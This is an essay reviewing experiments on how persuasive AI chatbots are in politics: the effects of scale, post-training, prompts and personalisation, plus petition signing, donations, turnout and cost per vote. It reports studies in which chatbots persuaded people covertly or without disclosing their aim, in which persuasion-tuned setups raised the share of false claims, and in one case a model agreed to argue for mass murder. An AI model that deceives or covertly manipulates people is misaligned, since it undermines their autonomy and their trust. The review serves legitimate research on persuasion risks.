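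The open models are the best evidence that scale itself helps, but the largest of them, Llama 3.1 405B, used about as much compute as GPT-4o. Only two models, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, used more, and their compute figures are outside estimates. The next table compares them with two versions of GPT-4o. The last column takes the older GPT-4o's result and adds the gain implied by the trend line for all models.

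| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Measured effect | Effect if only compute mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 | 10.3 |

The most persuasive of the four models is one of the two smallest. The versions of GPT-4o are thought to differ only in post-training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison.

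### What a hundredfold increase would add

The fitted line gives a simple formula:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

A hundredfold increase in compute is two tenfold increases, so the gain is about 3.2 points (interval roughly 2.1 to 4.3). Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a frontier model, one of the most advanced at the time, at 10.6 points. A model with a hundred times the compute would reach about 13.8 points if the linear trend continues that far.

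The line for developers' own models gives a much less precise estimate, a gain of 0.6 points with an interval from −2.4 to 3.7. This line matters because any model that large will probably come from a major developer with its own post-training. But it is based on ten estimates, and differences in post-training may obscure a real effect of scale. A gain of about 3 points is a reasonable central guess, though the evidence from commercial models is also compatible with no gain.

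### The earlier study of single messages

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. They found "sharply diminishing returns" to model size and predicted that the persuasiveness of written messages would soon reach a ceiling.

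The two sets of results follow the same type of curve, which can be described as either "diminishing returns" or "a steady gain per tenfold increase." In the message study, the effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If the larger model trains on the same amount of text, its compute also rises tenfold. If it trains on ten times as much text, its compute rises a hundredfold, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute is half as large, about 1.5 points. Under either assumption, the gain for single messages was close to or larger than the 1.6 points for conversations.

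Researchers disagree about whether persuasiveness will keep rising with model size. Hackenburg and colleagues scored messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed to meet these criteria, and once the researchers adjusted for the scores, size no longer had a statistically significant effect. The two most advanced models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, already had perfect scores, so they could not improve in this way. They were also not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Yet the study's fitted line implies a gap of almost 5 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the two advanced models.

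This explanation fits the low end of the range, where a larger model may persuade more simply because it can write a usable paragraph. But the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. Two versions of GPT-4o also differ by 3.5 points even though both write coherently, so something else must explain that gap.

### Training a model to persuade

The British experiments tested two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The second used a reward model, a separate AI model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one to send.

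Picking replies this way increased the effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used about fifty times the compute. An organisation without the money to train a large model could therefore get similar results from a small one, if it had thousands of recorded conversations to learn from. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much.

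Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. A prompt to use many facts and pieces of evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on deep canvassing and on appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Because chatbots were imitating these techniques in text, this result doesn't show how well they work for canvassers at the door.

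Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, and training it on data that also included age, party and other characteristics, but no version added more than 1 point.

The table converts these gains into the increase in compute that would produce the same gain on the line for all models.

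| Change | Points added | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in conversation instead of a 200-word text | 3.6 | about 180 times |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | about 160 times |
| GPT-4o in conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.9 | about 70 times |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | about 30 times |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.3 | about 30 times |
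| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | about 2.5 times |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | about 2 times |

The last column is very rough. Depending on where the slope falls within its interval, the newer post-training of GPT-4o could have the same effect as multiplying compute by anything from about 40 to 1,900. The order of the rows is more reliable, with personalisation last. All these gains are in stated attitudes, and methods that change attitudes do not reliably change behaviour.

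### More claims, and more false ones

With most of the successful changes, the chatbot made more factual claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in effects across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

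The later experiments with debaters and canvassers support this. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effects. After they adjusted for it, the AI had no detectable advantage over humans. The limit on length and speed that reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points also reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, a loss of 0.17 points for each claim removed. This is lower than the earlier figure of 0.30 points per claim, as one would expect if later claims in a conversation add less than earlier ones.

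However, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims by itself. A prompt that asks for evidence also changes the structure and tone of an argument, and the limit on length removed explanations along with facts. When the researchers tested both together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, so length alone is less likely to be responsible. But listeners may take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case without absorbing any of them.

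More claims also meant more errors. An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of each claim in the British conversations from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims above 50, which counted as accurate. The information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o much more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points.

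To estimate how persuasive the methods could be when combined, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation would work best. They then examined the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They made each prediction without using that conversation's own result, so that no conversation was selected just because its result happened to be high.

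| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on initial opponents (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Going by the trend line for all models, matching the gain of 6.5 points over the average condition would take roughly 12,000 times the compute. The most persuasive conversations also included about seven inaccurate claims each from the AI, compared with about one in an average conversation.

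The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than the reason the chatbot persuades. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when told to use made-up information than when given the ordinary information prompt. However, this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. A comparison of all the conditions provides better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

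### Do information prompts still work?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared this same information prompt with a plain instruction to persuade, and the information prompt had no overall benefit on these newer models. The table shows the effects in percentage points of support for or opposition to a policy, averaged over the issues.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
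|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *November 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The paper describes the prompt as helping Claude and Grok and hurting GPT, but the evidence that it hurt GPT is stronger. In August, only GPT-4.1's drop was clearly larger than chance would produce, and GPT-5 then showed a bigger drop. Claude and Grok gained in both rounds, but their gains could be due to chance.

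This is puzzling because OpenAI's models had responded especially well to the same prompt in Britain. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o both gained more from it than the older GPT-4o did.

Chen, Kalla and Le offer two explanations, which they call speculation. First, the prompt's effect may depend on the model, and they tested different models from those in earlier research. Second, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of information by forbidding their chatbots to use facts, which may have made the chatbots worse at arguing in general. The second explanation can't account for the disagreement with the British experiments, which added an instruction to use facts.

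That leaves the choice of model, but it is still unclear why that choice matters. The conversations, which GPT-5.2 rated for ten persuasive strategies, offer one clue. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for urging people to take some action, such as signing a petition, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging. Explicit sources and numbers were not associated with opinion change. Perhaps the information prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive by replacing calls to action with sources and numbers.

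Successful persuasion could also lead to calls to action, since a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only once the person has started to agree. Chen, Kalla and Le acknowledge this kind of problem, and an experiment that randomly told chatbots whether to urge action would address it.

The choice of issues may also matter. The British average covers hundreds of policies, including many that people had rarely thought about, whereas the American experiments used two familiar ones, the minimum wage and college tuition for unauthorised immigrants. Facts might be less persuasive when people have already heard many of them. But this would reduce the benefit for every model, and would not explain why GPT-5 lost almost half its effect.

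### Why test scores are a poor guide

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments compared models from different developers and did not isolate the effect of capability from that of other differences between the models. They note that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. During that period, chatbots' effect on support for resident tuition was 20.3 percentage points in both March and August 2025, although the participants differed. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a broad test of expert knowledge but was the least persuasive of the four models tested in November.

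Part of the reason is that persuasion depends on the listener as well as the model. A better argument may run into the same loyalty, values or lack of interest as a worse one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that there may be hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, though the experiments have not found one.

Developers also train models in ways that affect persuasion without making them better or worse at mathematics. Models that write longer replies have an advantage, and chatbots in the Yale experiments typically wrote 614 words in August and 757 in November. A model that refuses to argue has no effect, however capable it is. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful ideas, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed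 to almost every request, including ones about mass murder. Refusals hardly matter for ordinary politics. No model in the August experiment refused to argue its side, and only one conversation in November included a refusal.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Mathematics is much easier to test than persuasion, which requires a new experiment with hundreds or thousands of people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, nevertheless sees a clear trajectory in the published studies, from models that matched ordinary people to models that beat experts. The later studies used newer models, but they also allowed longer replies and used different prompts, issues and human opponents. The trajectory therefore accurately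 describes what AI systems can now do, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability.

### The newest models

The newest model with a published persuasion effect appears to be Claude Sonnet 5. Velez and colleagues tested it and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 on 1,000 people recruited online before running their eight-week field experiment. In a single conversation about universal basic income, Claude moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations towards the side it argued, and DeepSeek moved it by 0.56. By a rough calculation, the difference is a little under twice its standard error, so Claude was probably more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance.

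The pilot also shows why comparing separate studies is a risky way to track progress. In the main experiment, one open conversation on the same subject moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while even the less persuasive model in the pilot had an effect more than 1.5 times as large. Participants in the main experiment came from voter registers instead of an online research panel and had spent three months using the researchers' chatbot.

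No published experiment seems to give a comparable figure for the strongest models available at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Any estimate of their persuasive effect extrapolates from a trend line that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to models from May 2025 and earlier, and the commercial models in that group barely followed the trend. To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to test a new model and an old one, such as GPT-4o, at the same time, with the same prompt, issues and pool of participants.

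## From opinions to petitions and donations

Chatbots can change people's survey answers and also get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, so the model or prompt that changes opinions most in an experiment may not be the most useful to a campaign.

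### What counted as a signature

The experiments took place in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions from British campaign groups, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of them. Six petitions appeared in both experiments, making ten in all. None was about a party or a candidate.

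Participants rated their support for the petition and for the group behind it, then talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants were in a control group and instead talked to an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

Everyone then had the chance to sign. Those who said they wanted to had to open a petition page, enter their first and last names and email address, agree to receive emails from the group, and click a button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

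The researchers also measured other actions:

| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directing charity money to the petition's group and not elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own study bonus donated to the group | +4.9 pp, about 8p | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money for the group, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |

In the clicking task, people were asked to click the screen repeatedly, earning the group 3p a time. The effect on this task is the least robust of the four, because it is not statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded.

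The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points is weak evidence that newer models are better at getting people to sign petitions, because the second experiment also changed two of the petitions and most of the prompts. Both experiments used one prompt that asked for facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. The overall increase is therefore probably due partly to the new prompts and partly to differences in the models, petitions or participants.

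### Asking for money directly

The chatbots that had a small effect on donations were asking for a signature, and the donation question came afterwards. In their experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI ask for money, and the effect was much larger. The small effect may therefore not mean that chatbots struggle once an action costs money.

The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, while the control group had one about something non-political. Claude's instructions were to explain what an individual donation achieves. All participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

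Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. Claude persuaded more people to give something, by 6.0 points, but its larger advantage was in how much donors gave. The canvassers were again typing instead of talking in person, and participants were giving away a bonus they had only just earned, which is easier to ask for than a monthly direct debit from a stranger.

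About four and a half months later, participants made a new decision about donating, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it. This hardly matters to a charity that already has the money, but it would matter a lot to a party that needs people to act on polling day.

### Do the same chatbots win opinions and signatures?

The September experiment had 15 persuasive conditions (five AI models, each with three kinds of prompt). For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.05, whereas it would be close to 1 if the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Across the eight strategies in the March experiment, the correlation was 0.18, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

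These are correlations between 15 points and between eight, which is very few. A standard approximation gives the 95% interval for a correlation r across n conditions:

interval = tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3))

The interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The first interval rules out a near-perfect match between the two kinds of effect but not a moderate one, and the second rules out very little.

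Noise makes the problem worse. Each condition in September had only about 430 people, so chance alone could easily move its signing rate by four points. If the true differences between conditions were smaller than that, a strong correlation would look weak in the data. The paper is accurate when it reports "no evidence of a correlation", but its section heading overstates the result by calling the two "uncorrelated".

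The correlation also compares conditions, not people. It is compatible with individuals being more likely to sign once a chatbot has changed their mind.

There is better evidence that the effects on petition support and on signing work differently. Across conditions, people's ratings of how much they had learned from a conversation correlated with the effects on petition support at 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but with the effects on signing at −0.15 and −0.16. Even with so few conditions, figures that low are hard to reconcile with a true correlation near 0.87. Ratings and petition support may correlate partly because both are survey answers, and someone who enjoyed the conversation might rate everything highly. But the random assignment of prompts supports the same conclusion. In September, the prompt for facts about the issue moved petition support by 0.20 standard deviations,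 compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but the two had about the same effect on signatures.

### Eight ways to ask

The March experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each:

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Pick freely from all the others | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Agree when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
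| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how failing to act would feel | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact efficacy | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
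| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. It trailed the average of the other strategies by about four points, and this difference is probably real. The combined strategy's lead over implementation intentions could be due to chance.

Facts did move people to act, since a conversation full of them raised petition signing by 16 points. The choice of strategy made little difference to signing. The least effective strategy had about two-thirds of the effect of the best, whereas effects on attitudes ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no detectable effect on them.

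So most of the effect on signing probably comes from something that all eight conversations had in common, such as spending several minutes on the petition and then being urged to sign it, neither of which happened in the control group. The experiments did not include a chatbot that only described the petition and asked for a signature, so they don't show how much persuasion adds to a plain request.

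### Supporters sign, opponents reconsider

The chatbots mostly changed the attitudes of non-supporters and the behaviour of existing supporters (people who had rated the petition above 5 out of 7 beforehand). Supporters' ratings had less room to rise, but the researchers found that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory.

This split could also explain the missing correlation. Facts may move a doubter from opposition to mild agreement, which is a large change on the scale but not enough to make the person give an email address. A plan or a pledge may get a supporter to sign without changing the supporter's opinion.

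In an election, getting supporters to act means raising turnout. Lin and colleagues found hints of the same division between supporters and opponents in their American experiments. A supporter who turns out adds one vote to the candidate's lead, while an opponent who switches sides adds two.

### Human petition drives

Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed randomised experiments on human attempts to collect signatures, including face-to-face canvassing and direct messages on Twitter. The AI effects were comparable to the human ones and in many cases larger. They warn that the earlier studies vary considerably and that a chatbot conversation is a different kind of contact.

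The comparison is also weakened because some of the human studies took place in the field, where people who never read a message lower its measured effect, while the chatbots' audience was paid for its attention. The review therefore shows that AI effects on signing are large compared with others in the literature, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would collect more signatures than a human canvasser. The donation experiment is better evidence of how AI compares with humans because it randomly assigned people to one or the other, though it tested only one charity and one way of communicating.

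### From a signature to a vote

People who sign a petition accept at least the prospect of campaign emails, so a signature is much better evidence of persuasion than an answer on a 0–100 scale. But the petition page appears moments after the conversation, whereas voters have to remember to go to a polling station or post a ballot weeks later, after hearing from everyone else. Many of the people most open to persuasion by their own side would have voted anyway.

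Effects on recorded turnout tend to be much smaller. Vote Forward is a group whose volunteers write letters to voters. Its report *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* found that one letter campaign increased turnout by 0.6 percentage points and another by 0.1 points, which is too small to interpret. Turnout without letters was 33% in the first campaign's target group and 69% in the second's, which left fewer people for the second campaign to mobilise.

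An older chatbot has also raised turnout. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, found that reminders from Resistbot, a political chatbot, increased turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. The messages gave polling places and opening hours, and went to people who already used the service. The result is encouraging for reminders, but it provides little evidence about whether an LLM can argue a stranger into voting.

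Attitudes and turnout can even move in opposite directions. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) describes a field experiment with 14,000 people before the 2022 American midterms. Telling voters about the two parties' joint oversight of elections raised trust in elections by 5 points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured moderates felt less need to vote. A survey that measured only trust would have missed the drop in turnout.

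Research on AI voter guides, which inform people without taking a side, mostly measures only what participants report. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 Californians and Texans in which a guide increased people's intention to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher surveyed Californians before and after the November 2024 referendums and found that a chatbot called BallotBot had no clear effect on their reported turnout or vote choices. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second study compared the chatbot with an ordinary digital guide, which is a harder test.

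No experiment published in 2026 appears to have randomly assigned voters to a persuasive LLM chatbot and then checked official turnout records. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS*, a trial of an election-information chatbot planned for the November midterms, lists likelihood of voting as an outcome, but its chatbot does not campaign for anyone. Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in studies does not translate into the real world. There is too little evidence about votes to support that conclusion or its opposite.

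Turnout records would show who voted without relying on people's memory or honesty, but not whom they voted for, because the ballot is secret. To measure vote choice with official results, researchers would have to randomise whole precincts and compare the counts, as some older campaign experiments did.

The main obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d on turnout when about half of people vote, an experiment needs roughly

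people per group = 3.92 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 12.8 percentage points requires about 240 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 1 point requires about 39,000. Velez and colleagues recruited from state voter files, which would make it easy to match participants to turnout records, but they had to email 4.97 million voters to enrol 4,423. At that rate, enrolling two groups of 39,000 would take almost 90 million emails.

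Campaigns already reach enough voters to test whether AI conversations affect turnout. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, a company called Convos used AI to text more than a million voters in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race and had over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Its client's preferred candidate won by a large margin, but the win alone doesn't show how much the texts contributed. A similar campaign could randomly give half of the people who wrote back a persuasive conversation and the other half an unrelated one. With 10,000 replies, it could detect an effect on turnout of about 3 percentage points.

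## Turning a survey effect into votes

To win votes with a chatbot, a campaign has to reach people, get some of them to talk, and change their minds in a way that lasts until they vote. Each step loses people or shrinks the effect, and the losses multiply:

votes gained = people reached × share who engage × survey effect × field discount × persistence

The people reached are those who see an invitation to talk, such as an advertisement or a text message. The survey effect is the immediate change in the share of people who support a candidate or measure. The field discount is the fraction of that effect that remains in real conditions, so a field discount of 1% removes 99% of the effect. Persistence is the fraction of the remaining effect that lasts until the election.

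Suppose a campaign texts a million people, and 1% of them talk to its chatbot. In a survey, the same conversation raised support by 10 percentage points. If half of that effect remains in real conditions, and 40% of that lasts until polling day, the campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 votes. Even this assumes that everyone who talked to the chatbot votes.

A more persuasive chatbot might double that number, but a better way of starting conversations could multiply it by ten. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online content in general, argues that reach matters more because it varies more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The most persuasive conditions in the British chatbot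 experiments had less than twice the average effect, which fits this argument.

### Counting each loss once

The formula gives too low an answer if the effect put into it already includes a loss that the formula applies later. Persistence is the easiest loss to count twice. In the immigration study by Chen and colleagues, the effect fell from about 13 points initially to about 5 points five weeks later. A calculation that starts from 13 should include a persistence of about 40%, but one that starts from 5 should leave that step out because the fading has already happened.

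An estimate can also count engagement twice. The covert chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues moved a hypothetical ballot by about 1 point, on average, among everyone who received it, including those who never saw its argument. That figure already reflects fairly ordinary use, so converting it into votes requires multiplying it only by the number of users.

Repeated contact is harder to account for, because the same experiment gives no support for counting three conversations as three times the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

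### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns have limited money, so the cost of a vote is often more useful than the total:

cost per vote = cost per person who engages ÷ (survey effect × field discount × persistence)

Chen and colleagues used this approach to compare chatbots with advertisements. Campaign practitioners told them that unskippable YouTube ads had cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 elections, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that only 1% of the lasting 5-point effect would remain outside a survey. That leaves an effect of 0.05 points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

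For chatbots, they priced three ways of finding people to talk to. The costs include about 5 cents per conversation for running the model.

| Route | What happened | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | 14,523 accounts reached, 650 clicks, 55 conversations | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people reached, 102 conversations | $2.64 | $53 |
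| Prolific, the paid survey site | Participants' pay plus the site's fees | $2.39 | $48 |

Here the researchers assumed that the chatbot keeps its whole effect, so every 20 conversations produce one new supporter.

These "votes" are people who came to support a policy. The paper attaches the 5 points to the question about college tuition, but the chatbot's lasting effect on that question was 6.9 points. The 5 points are closest to the average of the study's three policy questions. Using 6.9 would make chatbots and advertisements cheaper by nearly the same proportion, so it hardly affects the comparison.

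The quality of the conversations matters more. In the trial that offered $1, 59% of people who opened the chat wrote nothing, so they saw only the chatbot's greeting. The table's 102 conversations include any in which the user wrote at least once, but a typical survey participant wrote four or five times. If we count only the 73 conversations in which the user wrote two or more messages, the cost rises to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per vote, which eliminates the apparent saving from paying people. Chen and colleagues also compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than people recruited through Prolific.

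### How many votes are available

A low price per vote is of little use if a campaign can gain only a few votes at that price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes under the same assumptions. Only some of those users live where an election is close.

Meta has a far larger audience, but few people respond. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid invitation to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They call this a possible upper limit because a university ran the advertisements, and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

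YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, which works out at 21,000 votes. Advertisements are probably much easier to scale than chatbots, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but these totals don't show it, because the Meta figure is larger. The YouTube total is small because the researchers assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their effect. If they kept 14%, the same month would produce 294,000 votes.

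### Two very different discounts

The $100 figure assumes that advertisements keep 1% of their survey effect, while the $48 figure assumes that chatbots keep 100%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may make chatbots look more effective than they are. The calculations below are not theirs, but use the paper's prices and its 5-point effect to show how much the two assumptions affect the comparison.

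If advertisements still cost $100 per vote, a chatbot must keep at least 48% of its survey effect to be cheaper through the Prolific route, and at least 74% through the unpaid Meta route. The result is even more sensitive to how much of their effect advertisements keep. If chatbots keep their full survey effect, advertisements become cheaper than every chatbot route once advertisements keep more than about 2% of theirs.

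| Advertisements keep | Chatbots keep | Advertisements, per vote | Chatbot via Prolific | Chatbot via unpaid Meta advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48 | $74 |
| 1% | 50% | $100 | $96 | $147 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48 | $74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 60% | 60% | $2 | $80 | $123 |

When the same discount applies to both persuaders, it cancels out, and the comparison depends on the price of getting someone's attention. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an ad view, so it has to be 48 to 74 times as effective to be worth buying. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports 2026 results in which chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than an advertisement, far too little to make up for the difference in price.

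The advertising price of $50 per 1,000 views also makes chatbots look cheaper by comparison. In Google's own data, the price was $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, an advertisement that keeps 1% of its effect costs $5 to $16 per vote, and chatbots cost more than that even if they keep all of their effect. Chatbots are cheaper per vote only with both the $50 price and the harshest discount.

### Where the discounts come from

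The 1% is the lowest answer in a small survey of experts. Chen and colleagues invited 17 academics and campaign practitioners, and 12 replied. They told the experts that a video about immigration had moved opinion by 16 points immediately after viewing, and asked what share of that effect would remain one day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and the highest was 60%.

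The 12 answers vary so widely that their median is only a rough guide. Chen and colleagues preferred the minimum because campaigns have often had effects close to zero and because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. That reasoning is fair for candidates in general elections, but the video was about a policy, and field experiments have found effects of several points on ballot measures. The experts were also judging an effect one day later, so their figures already include a little fading. Applying them to an effect measured after five weeks counts the first day's fading twice, though this error is probably small compared with the disagreement among the experts.

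Nobody asked these experts about chatbots, so the $341 is an illustration, not a forecast. A chatbot might well keep more of its effect outside the survey than a video does, because someone who types several replies is already paying attention, while people can look away from an advertisement that the survey told them to watch carefully. That is a decent reason to discount the two effects differently, but it doesn't justify leaving the chatbot's effect undiscounted, because people who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot may already be supporters and can leave as soon as it irritates them.

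Velez and colleagues come closest to measuring how much to discount a chatbot's survey effect. Among people who heard the covert chatbot's argument because of their assignment, the effect was about 19% of the survey conversation's effect. The figure was about 40% among participants who had an opening for such a conversation in the 24 hours before the survey, and about 25% among those who had one in the week before. The researchers chose these groups afterwards, based on what participants did during the experiment, so the differences may not be due to timing.

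All of these figures are below the 48% that the cheapest chatbot route needs. But the covert chatbot made only passing remarks, so 19% is a poor estimate for a chatbot that someone has agreed to debate. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised it moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. So a familiar chatbot can persuade people when someone chooses the subject in advance.

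### Voters who already ask chatbots

A conversation would cost almost nothing if voters started it themselves, and some do. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people from 12 to 18 October, shortly before the midterm elections. Learning candidates' positions and checking facts were among the most common reasons for using chatbots this way.

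Britain had a higher figure two years earlier. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots around the 2024 general election to find information relevant to their choice. The two surveys asked different questions about different kinds of election, so they don't show that Americans are less interested or that use has fallen.

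Usage records give much smaller numbers. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states with primaries in May, the political share rose by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, relative to 22 states that voted later. Velez and colleagues cite company figures showing that by the last week of September, 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

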